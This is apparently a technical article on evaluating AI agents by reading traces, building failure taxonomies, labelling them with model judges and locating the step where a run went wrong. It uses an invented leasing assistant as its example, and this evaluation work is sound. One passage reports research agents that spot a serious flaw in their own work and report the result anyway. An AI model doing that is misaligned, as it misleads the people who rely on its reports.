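A model can also condemn good work because it lacks knowledge. In a model-written failure analysis that Zhang and colleagues present as representative, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviews a report about plugins for Obsidian, a note-taking program. It lists a plugin called Bases as "fabricated software", but Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announced Bases as an official plugin in May 2025, and Obsidian released it to the public that August. Gemini also dismisses the archiving of another plugin on 28 July 2025 as an "entirely false" event, but the plugin's own page,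 *Database folder plugin* by RafaelGB, carries a notice with that date.

Most likely, these events happened after Gemini's training data ended, so it misclassified recent facts as made up. Its analysis even included a root cause, which was that the agent had blended community wishes into a plausible product. Other complaints in the same analysis, such as the missing comparison tables that the user had asked for, required no outside knowledge. A reader who checked only those complaints would have trusted the rest.

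A model with web access could have looked up Bases, and one line in the prompt would cover the virtual tours, but someone has to know what that line should say. Husain's note about the renter who wanted a study depends on a view of what the assistant is for, and a team may not have put that view into words until someone read a conversation like this one and was bothered by it.

The other objection is criteria drift. Hamel's Blog gives the example of a support agent that hands every refund request to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer with a checklist would mark the agent as correct each time. Someone might need to read several of these conversations before realising how frustrating the process is for customers and deciding that the policy itself is the problem.

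*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) shows the same thing on a larger scale. The study covers 900 agent traces, read by hand with no categories fixed in advance. Patterns that emerged in one model's traces prompted checks of traces already read from other models. The reading took a long time because individual traces ran to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is partly why Roig limited the study to three models.

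### Using a model to direct attention

Atla agrees that people should look at traces but argues that they don't need to look at all of them. It tuned its judge to flag too much because later stages can discard a false alarm but can't recover a faulty step the judge missed. The person then goes straight to the suspicious steps and accepts or dismisses each one.

The 88.5% acceptance rate supports this plan, but a leasing team should expect a lower one. Atla doesn't say how many of the new traces came from failed runs, and a judge that over-flags will raise more false alarms when most traces are fine.

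Disagreement between models may be a better guide to which traces need expert review than any single model's flags. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people label texts, and found that human experts agreed with each other 93% of the time when the models agreed, but 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Traces that split the models are therefore good candidates for expert review, since the team's standards are likely still unclear there. The method fails when all the models lack the same fact. For example, if five models all lack the information that the complex offers only in-person tours, all five could pass the virtual tour.

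Recent studies with far more material than a leasing team still have people label the failures. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations with supporting evidence. Two people then read each complete run and decided every label. The drafts saved them writing, but a reader who sees a draft first may defer to it. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra checked routine labels of what an agent was doing at each turn and changed 9.5% of them, but one of the researchers labeled the reasons for failure in the 67 unsuccessful runs.

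Of the two objections to delegating the first reading, the one about product knowledge has more direct evidence than the one about criteria drift. Neither Atla nor the two research teams tested whether people who start from a model's notes end up with worse standards than people who start from raw traces.

At Husain's pace of thirty seconds a trace, a person can annotate the first 30 traces from a leasing assistant in 15 minutes, so using a model for them would save almost no time. A model saves more time on the thousands of traces that follow, where over-flagging makes sense.

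The team can also test the model on those 30 traces without showing it the person's notes, then count how many of the person's findings the model missed and how many of the model's extra findings the person accepts on a second look. Atla's step-by-step results don't include a count of misses. Thirty traces are enough to detect a model that misses most of what the person found.

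## Grouping notes into failure categories and labelling traces with them

A team can't count failures directly from free-text notes, because a reader may describe the same problem as "double-booked" one day and "old tour still there" the next. To know how often the problem happens, the team needs one name for both. Axial coding groups the notes into named categories, and labelling assigns those categories to traces. A language model can do either job in seconds, but its groups usually look sensible at first glance, so mistakes in them are easy to miss.

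### Ten notes from the leasing assistant

Suppose a reader has written ten notes and a model has sorted them into four groups. The last column shows what a person who knows the product might do with them. (The notes and groups are invented for illustration.)

| | Note | Model's group | Person's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offered a virtual tour, but all tours are in person | Scheduling issues | Offers a tour type that doesn't exist |
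| 2 | Asked to move a tour; new one booked, old one still in calendar | Scheduling issues | Leaves the old booking in place |
| 3 | "Two weeks from Friday" booked for this Friday | Scheduling issues | Misreads a relative date |
| 4 | Deposit dispute, mentioned a lawyer, never reached a human | Escalation issues | Missed handoff |
| 5 | Asked twice for a person, got the office hours | Escalation issues | Missed handoff |
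| 6 | Renter complains of "lag" | Performance issues | Slow reply |
| 7 | Renter gave up after waiting a minute for an answer | Performance issues | Slow reply |
| 8 | Price search timed out, so assistant said nothing was vacant | Performance issues | Reports a failed search as no vacancies |
| 9 | Resident app crashes after login | Login issues | Crash after login |
| 10 | Login takes too long | Login issues | Slow login |

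The model has made both of the errors that Husain and Shankar warn about, as notes 6, 9 and 10 show. Note 8 is a less obvious case. A timeout is a performance problem, but the harm to the renter came from a false statement about vacancies, which the assistant could stop making even if the search stayed slow.

The person keeps two notes together if the same change would probably fix both and a colleague could apply the category's name without asking what it means. Notes 4 and 5 meet both conditions. The three scheduling notes don't meet the first, because one needs a line in the prompt, another needs a new tool and the third needs better handling of dates.

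Eight categories is a reasonable start for ten notes, even though six of the categories hold a single note, because having too many is easier to fix than having too few. You can merge two categories later by adding their labels together, but to split one you have to go back to every trace that carries its label.

A model can also leave out a category. Bakshi records that in one lesson of Husain and Shankar's course, ChatGPT's first set of categories had no category for "Did not invoke tool". The course therefore has people apply the model's categories to their notes by hand before relying on them, so they can spot a missing category when a note doesn't fit any of the others.

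Each category then needs a short definition with a rule, an example and a near miss. For a missed handoff, the rule might be that the renter asked for a person or mentioned legal action, and the conversation ended without a transfer. A renter who only asks when the office opens would be a near miss.

### One prompt, or clusters of similar notes

The simplest way to get a first set of groups is to put all the notes, numbered, into one prompt with a few facts about the product and a rough number of groups to make. For each group, the model returns a name, a definition and the numbers of the notes in it. A model sorting a long list may drop or repeat items, so a few lines of code can check that every number comes back exactly once. The prompt should also let the model leave a note ungrouped, because otherwise the model will put odd notes in the nearest group.

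The alternative divides the work between a clustering algorithm and a model:

1. An embedding model computes an embedding for each note, which places similar notes close together.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the notes by distance. Agglomerative clustering, for example, starts with every note on its own and keeps merging the two closest clusters.
3. Someone chooses the settings that determine how many clusters remain.
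4. A language model reads the notes from one cluster at a time, and writes a name and definition for it.

The number of clusters in step 3 is partly a matter of taste, but a *silhouette score* can help. For one note, let *a* be its average distance to the other notes in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the notes in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

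A note with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A score near 1 means that the note fits its cluster well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the average scores for seven cluster counts between 5 and 100.

Atla compared clustering with a single prompt on critiques of agent traces, tuning each method to return between five and ten groups. The single prompt produced vague names such as "inappropriate handoffs". Clustering separated handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand off to a support agent, and these two problems probably need different fixes. 87.5% of the names from clustering counted as specific, compared with 54.7% of those from the single prompt.

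A model judge produced those percentages. Three people agreed on what "specific" meant over two rounds of review, and Atla then tuned the judge on a small set of examples, where its recall (true positive rate) reached only 0.714. The gap between the percentages is wide enough that clustering probably did give more specific names. But Atla's score doesn't measure whether a name fits the notes in its cluster, and a specific name can still be wrong for half of them.

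Clustering may not prevent the login error either. "App crashes after login" and "login takes too long" both mention login, so an embedding model could easily place them close together. It might also separate "lag" from "waited a minute for an answer", which describe the same problem in different words.

One prompt is enough to group the forty or so errors that a hundred traces might yield, because a person can correct the result in a few minutes. Clustering makes more sense for thousands of notes, when nobody will read every group in full. Atla says it can cap how many traces from a cluster go into the naming prompt, so that the prompt fits in the model's context window.

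Pitre and colleagues combined categories chosen in advance with clustering to sort 3,211 failed runs in which several models had debated a question before answering. They began with six broad categories, such as failures of consensus and failures to recover from an error. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each run, wrote three to eight short tags with evidence, and assigned the tags to the broad categories, leaving out any that fitted poorly. The researchers clustered only the tags left out, and another model then decided whether each cluster was a new category, an existing one or neither. They ran clustering again on any category with more than 600 distinct tags to see whether it should be split. They estimated that the model calls cost less than $25 in total.

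They also tested the taxonomy. Before seeing it, three people each read 200 failed runs and described what had gone wrong. The taxonomy had a fine-grained category for 93.4% of the errors they described. A leasing team could handle leftovers the same way, by assigning new notes to its existing categories and clustering only those that don't fit.

### Matching clusters from one round to the next

After a month of fixes and new traffic, a team will want to cluster its notes again. The new clusters will be in a different order and have slightly different members, so it's hard to tell which one corresponds to last month's "missed handoff" category. Keeping the old categories and sorting new notes into them by hand avoids this problem, but Atla found that applying one taxonomy across three benchmarks this way took several weeks.

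Atla's solution is to match old and new clusters by the notes they share. Suppose that the notes from two old clusters now fall into two new ones as follows. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

| Old cluster | Now in new cluster 1 | Now in new cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling errors | 10 | 9 |
| Missed handoffs | 9 | 1 |

Taking the largest overlap first would match rescheduling errors with cluster 1. Missed handoffs would then be matched with cluster 2, which contains only one of the ten missed-handoff notes, and the two matches together would preserve 11 notes. Matching rescheduling errors with cluster 2 and missed handoffs with cluster 1 preserves 18. The *Hungarian algorithm* quickly finds the pairing with the largest total, even with dozens of clusters.

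In Atla's example, the number of traces from a coding agent grew by about 30% between two rounds of clustering. One cluster absorbed another, and a new one appeared. One-to-one matching can't represent a merger, so a person still has to check any old cluster left unmatched. Between rounds, Atla assigns each new note to the nearest existing cluster, which keeps the counts current without clustering everything again.

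### How AdaMAST builds a taxonomy

The methods so far group existing notes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which builds a taxonomy from raw traces without human notes. It was designed mainly to give agents feedback on their own failures, but the taxonomy is also useful to people.

In the *analysis* phase, a model reads a sample of traces and describes the subject area, the roles of any separate agents, and the common kinds of error. Ordinary code checks for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and replies that stop midway.

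In the *curation* phase, the model proposes three kinds of failure codes. System-level codes cover problems in the software around the model, such as a leasing assistant repeating the same calendar call. Role-specific codes cover failures in one agent's job, such as a reviewing agent approving every draft, so an application with only one agent may have none. Domain-specific codes cover errors in knowledge of the task, such as misreading a lease term. Each code has a name, a description and the kind of evidence to look for.

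The *consolidation* phase removes duplicates, repairs unclear names and drops codes that the traces don't support. Across 203 runs of the pipeline, the median taxonomy size fell from 24 codes to 20. A typical run needs 17 model calls to get this far, plus any repairs.

The draft taxonomy must then pass an agreement test. Four model annotators label five held-out traces. They first look for errors independently, then compare findings, keep the errors that at least two of them accept, and assign codes, with up to two rounds of discussion. To pass, the taxonomy needs an average kappa between pairs of annotators of at least 0.75 and a coverage score of at least 0.70, which guards against failures that no code describes. If it falls short, AdaMAST merges, adds or redefines codes and tries again on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

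### Why agreement between models isn't enough

A high kappa here shows that four models apply the codes similarly, but Cemri and colleagues say it doesn't show that the codes are correct. Models that all lack the same fact about a product can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as they might be about the invented virtual tour.

Agreement of 0.75 is easier to reach than it sounds because the annotators discuss their labels before the final comparison and only have to agree on the broad area of each failure, not the exact code. Merging codes can also raise agreement. If annotators kept confusing "crash after login" with "slow login", combining the two codes would remove the disagreement but recreate the error that Husain and Shankar warn about.

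Cemri and colleagues therefore also compared AdaMAST with human experts on TRAIL, a collection of agent traces also used to test whether models can locate errors. Four software engineers had annotated 117 of the traces using a hand-made list of 20 categories. AdaMAST built its own taxonomy of 29 codes without seeing their labels. A panel of four models then labelled the traces twice with the same prompts, once with each list. Agreement with the experts was 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes and 0.516 with the hand-made list.

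Surprisingly, models matched the experts better with a different list from the one the experts had used, probably because AdaMAST's codes are more specific. For example, TRAIL has a single category for misinterpreting a tool's output, while AdaMAST has six codes for the same kind of error, including one for copying the wrong span of text and another for misreading images or audio. These specific errors may be easier for a model to identify than misinterpretation in general.

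The result is weaker than the two kappas suggest, though, because they measure agreement on only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures. The 0.682 also counts a label if any one of the four models gave it. Requiring two models lowers it to 0.500, and requiring three lowers it to 0.307. When the models also had to cite evidence and discuss their labels, agreement at the two-model threshold rose to 0.725, but on TRAIL's 20 individual categories agreement was still only about 0.34. So AdaMAST's labels are a reasonable guide to the general area of a failure, but they will often differ from an expert's on exactly what a team needs to fix.

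Cemri and colleagues also measured how much the taxonomies overlapped across six domains, including competitive programming, mathematics and a simulated marketplace. They used the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of codes that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 codes would score if they had five in common (5 / 35). When the researchers grouped the codes into general families, such as looping or breaking the required format, the overlap rose to 0.50.

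This is some evidence against using a ready-made list of failure modes. A general list would probably include "ignores the required format", but it wouldn't include "offers a tour that the complex doesn't provide". The 0.14 may exaggerate the difference, because two taxonomies built from the same traces could also differ if the model names and divides the failures differently each time.

### How many traces a taxonomy needs

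After labelling all 3,211 failed debates, Pitre and colleagues checked how many they would have needed to sample to encounter every category. They drew ten random samples at each of several sizes and counted the categories that appeared.

| Traces sampled | Broad categories found | Finest categories found (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 80.8% |
| 200 | All | 91.9% |
| 500 | All | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | All | 99.2% |

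On average, 50 traces contained about 21 of the 26 most specific categories, and the next 150 added only three more. The categories still missing were rare. For example, only 14 of the 3,211 runs contained a misread tool result, so a random sample of 50 has about a 20% chance of including one, while a sample of 500 has about a 91% chance.

A leasing team would need more traces than this to get the same coverage. Every run in the sample had failed, and most had several labels, but many of the leasing assistant's conversations contain no serious fault. The researchers also had their categories before they drew their samples, whereas a team creating its own may need to see several examples of a failure before noticing that it deserves a category.

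AdaMAST gives a rough idea of how a list of codes grows when a model builds it from scratch. It produced 13 codes from 5 traces of mathematics problems, 17 from 10, 16 from 20 and 21 from 40, so the list less than doubled while the number of traces grew eightfold.

These results support reading a modest first batch and then looking for rare failures with other methods, such as targeted sampling. If a rare failure could do serious harm, like a mishandled legal complaint, the team can add a category for it before seeing any examples.

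### Labelling notes and traces

Once the categories are settled, a model can use them to label everything the team has collected. For notes, Hamel's Blog suggests using a very simple prompt to give the model one note and the list of failure modes and ask which apply. A note may need two labels or none. If the prompt doesn't allow for "none of these", the model will put new kinds of failure into old categories.

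Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*) used problems that matched no existing failure pattern to improve their taxonomy of failures in AI agents that carry out scientific research. A model first described problems without seeing any list of patterns, then matched each problem to one pattern or to none. When the same kind of problem repeatedly went unmatched, the researchers added a pattern for it. They stopped when further annotation suggested no new patterns.

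Labelling a raw trace is harder than labelling a note, because the model has to find the failure before it can name it. When Pitre and colleagues asked models to label whole debates directly, the results varied widely between models and categories, and were especially weak on the finest ones. Their full pipeline, which summarised each run and extracted evidence first, did much better. Against human labels it reached an F1 of 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on fine ones. *F1* combines precision, which is the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall:

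F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A leasing team can get a similar benefit by having a model write a critique of each trace first, and then labelling the critique.

Making a model go through a long checklist can also make its judgments less accurate. Cemri and colleagues asked two Qwen models to predict whether runs on mathematics problems had succeeded, with AdaMAST's taxonomy in the prompt. Requiring the models to check every code and cite evidence before answering lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real flaws in successful runs and then called those runs failures. The same effect is likely when labelling leasing conversations, so a trace with a label isn't necessarily a failed one.

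### A second model to check the labels

A model often applies a category too freely, and one remedy is to have another model call review its decisions. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, using 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, an open-source organisation. In the emails, members debated whether software projects were ready to leave a trial period. GPT-4o checked each email for six kinds of argument, such as whether a project's mentors were engaged, and wrote a short reason for every label.

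The labels had F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00 on a test set that the researchers had deliberately filled with relevant emails. When one of the researchers checked 60 positive labels per category from the full collection, between 8% and 53% were wrong, depending on the category.

Nearly all the errors were of two kinds. In some, the model ignored part of the definition, for example by counting any mention of a mentor. In others, it applied the label when the writer was discussing a criterion without applying it. The leasing equivalent of this second error would be labelling a conversation as a missed handoff because the renter asked whether deposit questions normally go to a person.

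For the four categories with the most errors, a second prompt gave GPT-4o the email, the definition, the first reason and a description of these two errors. GPT-4o could then confirm or remove the label. An early version of the prompt removed too many labels, because one bad reason was enough to reject a label even when other reasons were good. The researchers therefore told the model to keep any label with at least one valid reason.

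| Category | Wrong among 60 positive labels | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technology and market | 47% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Community vitality | 12% | 0.92 | Not reviewed |
| Corporate involvement | 8% | 0.94 | Not reviewed |

The reviewer also made mistakes. In the audited sample for mentor engagement, it removed 27 of the 32 wrong labels, but also 7 of the 28 correct ones. For policy compliance, it removed none of the correct labels, but only 7 of the 12 wrong ones.

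The improvements in F1 are probably slightly overstated. Only about six of the 150 random emails in the final test set were about mentor engagement, so Dunivin and colleagues supplemented the set with audited labels, and they had also used similar audits to learn what the reviewer should look for. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer errors in the first place. The method still adds little work, because the second prompt only had to review the 15% of the first model's decisions that were positive. The second prompt can't recover failures that the first model missed, so a team still needs to check a sample of unlabelled traces.

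### Errors that all point the same way

Labelling errors distort counts most when they consistently favour one category. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* examined how AI agents spend their effort when searching for security flaws. The researchers labelled some turns by hand, with good agreement (kappa 0.81), and wrote a script to apply their rules to all 32,924 turns. GPT-6 Astra then checked the script's labels against the definitions and found that the script often mislabelled reading code to test a specific theory as reading code to understand it in general.

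Correcting the rule changed 3,128 labels, fewer than 10% of the total. But 3,065 of those changes were in the same direction, so the share of tokens that agents spent on reasoning about vulnerabilities rose from 4.8% to 17.3%.

The model's correction could have been wrong too, so two researchers labelled a new sample without seeing the script's labels or the model's reasons. The revised labels matched their consensus on 188 of 200 random turns and on 96 of 100 turns near the boundary between the two categories.

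A leasing team can look for this kind of error by listing the categories on which its model and its expert disagree, and the direction of each disagreement. If the model labels 15 slow replies as slow logins and never does the reverse, overall agreement may be fine, but the count of slow logins will be far too high.

Evaluators also need to measure agreement separately for each category, because an average can hide large differences. Fei and colleagues gave a model judge access to each research agent's files and let it run code. Its kappa against expert labels was 0.75 across 45 failure patterns and 0.83 across four root causes, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 for a single model call that read only the transcript. Fei and colleagues found that failures with concrete evidence, such as a report that contradicts the code, were easier to label reliably than failures of reasoning. The paper doesn't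 give separate figures for the two kinds, but the table of Apache categories shows how wide such gaps can be.

For the leasing assistant, "double booking" should be among the easier categories to label, since double bookings appear in the calendar. "Awkward reply" will be harder for both people and models. The team might wait until that category is more clearly defined before basing decisions on its count.

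### Counting the labels

The simplest method is to count the traces in which each category appears at least once. Counting notes instead would rank six slow replies in a single conversation above one double booking in each of five conversations.

In the taxonomies that Cemri and colleagues examined, the most common 20% of codes accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of all labels. A leasing team will probably also find a few large categories and many small ones.

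Counts also depend on how many problems the model is told to find. Fei and colleagues told their judge to find 25 to 40 separate problems in each run, and their software normally rejected reports with fewer than 28. The average run received labels for about 16 of the 45 failure patterns. The most common one, in which an agent identifies a serious flaw in its own work and then reports the result anyway, appeared in 82.5% of runs. That may be a real weakness of research agents, but a judge that has to meet a quota will include more doubtful cases than one that is allowed to report no problems. The quota may also make strong and weak agents look more alike than they are.

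A category can be frequent without being the one that makes conversations fail. Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Sticking with a wrong interpretation after being corrected occurred in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. They used different prompts for the two groups, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 8% and 60% is too large to dismiss.

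A leasing team could make the same comparison between conversations that led to a tour and those in which the renter gave up. If slow replies are equally common in both, speeding them up may not win many more tenants. The team can also use a sample of human labels to estimate the model's error rates and correct its counts for them.

### False patterns in small slices

Once every trace has labels, it's tempting to ask a model what else is in the data. Hamel's Blog suggests looking for patterns such as slow replies that mostly affect people on mobile devices. A finding like this could point to a cause, but it needs a comparison first. If 4,000 of 5,000 conversations take place on phones, and 40 of the 50 complaints about slow replies come from phones, then most complaints do come from mobile users. But the complaint rate is 1% on phones and 1% everywhere else. (The figures are invented for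 illustration.)

Searching many slices of the data can turn up differences that are due to chance. If a model compares five failure modes across eight slices, such as weekends, evenings, new renters and particular buildings, it runs 40 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If no slice really differs from the rest, the team should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false patterns. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false pattern is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

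A language model makes this worse because it can produce an explanation for any pattern it finds. If it is told that missed handoffs are more common on Sundays, it will suggest that the office is closed, which makes the pattern seem more credible without adding any evidence.

The strictest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) is 0.00125 or less. This avoids most false patterns but also misses some real ones.

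The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. For the k-th smallest of 40, the limit is (k / 40) × 0.05. The procedure finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that result along with all those before it. Suppose that four of the 40 tests have p-values below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Result |
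|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.00375 | Reject |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.005 | Reject |

(The p-values are invented for illustration.) Without a correction, the team would have investigated all four patterns. The Bonferroni correction would have kept only the first.

Pitre and colleagues used this procedure when they tested how the design of a debate affected its failures. They ran 252 tests, enough to produce about 13 false patterns by chance. Among the results that remained significant, giving the models retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Increasing the number of models from three to seven had no significant effect on how often debates failed.

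Both corrections require knowing how many comparisons were made, and a model analysing a spreadsheet may report only the most striking ones. It's safer to have code run a fixed list of comparisons and let the model comment on the results. The team can also treat any pattern as a guess and test it on the next month's traces. If missed handoffs really are more common on Sundays, one planned test on new conversations should show it.

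## Locating the step where an agent run went wrong

Counting failure modes may show that a leasing assistant often books tours for the wrong day, but not what to fix. The model may have misread the date, the calendar tool may have returned the wrong slots, or the prompt may have omitted today's date. *Failure attribution* means tracing a failed run back to the step that caused it or, in a system with several agents, to the agent responsible.

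The following run starts on Monday 1 June. (The trace is invented for illustration.)

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The renter asks for a tour "two weeks from Friday" |
| 2 | The model works out the date as 5 June, but the renter means 19 June |
| 3 | The calendar tool returns a free slot at 10:00 on 5 June |
| 4 | The assistant offers "Friday at 10" and the renter accepts |
| 5 | The booking tool books 5 June at 10:00 |
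| 6 | The assistant confirms the tour for Friday |
| 7 | The assistant sends a reminder on 4 June, and the renter replies that they are out of town |

The mistake is at step 2, but the failure doesn't become visible until step 7. Steps 3, 5 and 6 are sensible responses to a wrong date, so a reader will find little wrong with them when judging each step by itself. Someone starting from the complaint will probably look at the booking first.

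Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and let the later steps adapt. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a *decisive error*. In symbols, let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds:

step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

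If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the leasing run, that is step 2, because correcting it would save the run. Correcting step 4 might save it too, since a renter who read "Friday 5 June" could have objected.

The steps after the mistake that made a run fail often look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover, which are much more conspicuous than the click.

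### Three ways to prompt a model

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods of asking a language model for the decisive step:

- *All at once.* The model reads the task and the whole trace, then names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step.* The model sees the trace one step at a time and decides after each whether a mistake has occurred. The search stops at the first "yes".
- *Binary search.* The model reads the whole trace and decides which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.

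For a run of 52 steps, judging the whole run at once takes one call, judging it step by step takes up to 52, and a binary search takes about six. Each method can fail differently. In the leasing run, a step-by-step judge has to notice the wrong date at step 2, before the renter has complained, and a false alarm at step 1 would end the search too soon. A binary search may pick the second half because the complaint is there, and it can't return to the first half, where the wrong date is.

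To test these methods, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering questions with web searches, files and code. An algorithm assembled the team of agents for 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and average about 52 steps. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

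In the 2025 results, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. On the hand-crafted runs, no method found the right step more than about 9% of the time. The agent is easier to identify because there are only a few to choose from. For an application with a single agent, like the leasing assistant, only step accuracy matters.

### Newer models on the same runs

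*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the all-at-once prompt on the 126 algorithm-generated runs. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 45.2% of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.6% on one pass and 50.0% on another, and Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% both times. These scores are nearly twice the best result on these runs in the original Who&When study (25.4%), but the newest models tested still miss the decisive step about half the time.

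The differences between these models are too small to rank them. With 126 runs, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 is 36.5% to 54.0%. The answers also vary between passes. Claude Opus 5 got the same score twice but named a different step in nine runs. The prompt cut every step to 1,500 characters, which shortened about a quarter of them and may have lowered scores by removing useful evidence. Who&When has been public since May 2025, so newer models may have seen its labels in training, which could have raised their scores.

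The best prompting method is less clear. Zhao and colleagues compared all three methods on ten models, and all-at-once prompting scored highest or tied for highest on seven. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.2%, against 39.7% for step by step and 42.1% for binary search. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with three other recent models, tested on all 184 runs. With GLM-5.2, for example, all-at-once prompting found the exact step in 17.9% of runs, step by step in 27.2% and binary search in 31.5%.

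The longer runs in the second test may explain part of the difference. Miscounting may also contribute, because 28.8% of GLM-5.2's all-at-once answers were off by exactly one step. In those cases, the model may have found the right step but given the wrong number, or it may have picked the message next to the faulty one. Printing a number beside every step and asking the model for a quotation as well as the number would make these errors easier to catch.

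### Following the dependencies between steps

In the leasing run, step 5 is wrong only because it uses the date from step 2. Several newer methods make the model identify such dependencies before it chooses the step where the run went wrong.

Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this in four stages:

1. A model reads the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. It writes down how the task should go and what could go wrong. The trace is held back because a run built on an early mistake can look perfectly consistent.
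2. The model summarises the trace in short windows and lists suspect steps, such as those that depart from the expected course or ignore an error from a tool.
3. It labels how the suspect steps relate. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, have nothing to do with it, or introduce a new error. FALAT drops suspects whose effects never reached the final answer.
4. For the three most likely suspects, the model asks whether the step introduced the error or inherited it, and whether correcting it would have led to the right answer. It picks the earliest that passes, then compares it with the two steps on either side.

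For the leasing run, the first stage might set the expectation that the assistant will work out the date, check the calendar and confirm the full date with the renter. Step 2 departs from this. Steps 3 and 5 only build on step 2, so FALAT would attribute the failure to step 2.

FALAT named the exact step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs with MiniMax 2.5, and in 29.1% of the hand-crafted runs with DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that also builds a graph of causes, scored 37.3% and 10.3% with the same models. The summaries contributed most to FALAT's accuracy. When Rafi and colleagues removed them from a version that used GPT-5.4-Mini, accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs and by 5.0 on the hand-crafted runs.

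Rafi and colleagues conclude that a stronger model isn't enough without a structured search. That conclusion looks doubtful for short runs, where GPT-6 Astra, given a single prompt, did about as well as FALAT. However, the two tests differ in their details, and FALAT used weaker models. FALAT may still help on long runs, for which Zhao and colleagues have no results.

DeFA draws a graph of the whole run. Some links follow from how the system works, such as one between a tool request and its result, and others from content, such as one between a search and a later calculation that uses a number it returned. DeFA then looks for events that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each came from and what it affected, and has a model choose the step where the run went wrong from those on these paths.

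Deng and colleagues describe a team of agents that has to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves a table at step 12, another compares the rankings at step 16, and the team reports five films at step 19, but the correct answer is six. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the search was fine. The second agent left the film out of the comparison at step 16. The human annotators had marked the same step.

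DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% to 52.7% of all 184 runs, depending on the model. This was 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points better than the best of seven other methods with the same model. FALAT's two best scores would average about 41% over the same runs, but it used older models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues avoid asking a model for its opinion at all. Their method, SOAP, runs the trace through a small open-weight model and reads that model's internal states. Each step gets a base score for how unusual it looks. SOAP then uses the model's attention (a measure of how much it draws on earlier text while processing later text) to pass suspicion backwards:

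final score of a step = its base score + γ × the weighted average base score of the later steps that depend on it

The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later steps count. If the booking and the confirmation both look odd and both depend heavily on step 2, step 2 moves up the list. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. These are good results for such a small model, but the test used only half of the runs, including only 29 hand-crafted ones. SOAP also needs some runs with known decisive steps to choose its settings.

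A published score may not carry over to a team's own setup. CHIEF's originally reported score on the hand-crafted runs was 29.3%. When Rafi and colleagues reran it with three other models, it scored between 10.3% and 17.0%, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues got between 2.3% and 14.9%.

### Scores that a guess can match

Guessing by position can score well on some of these benchmarks, because the decisive step tends to fall in the same place. In an October 2026 audit, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif compare attribution methods with rules that ignore the trace's content, such as always choosing the first step, or always the middle or last one. If a method can't beat the best of these rules, its score isn't evidence that it found the error by analyzing the run.

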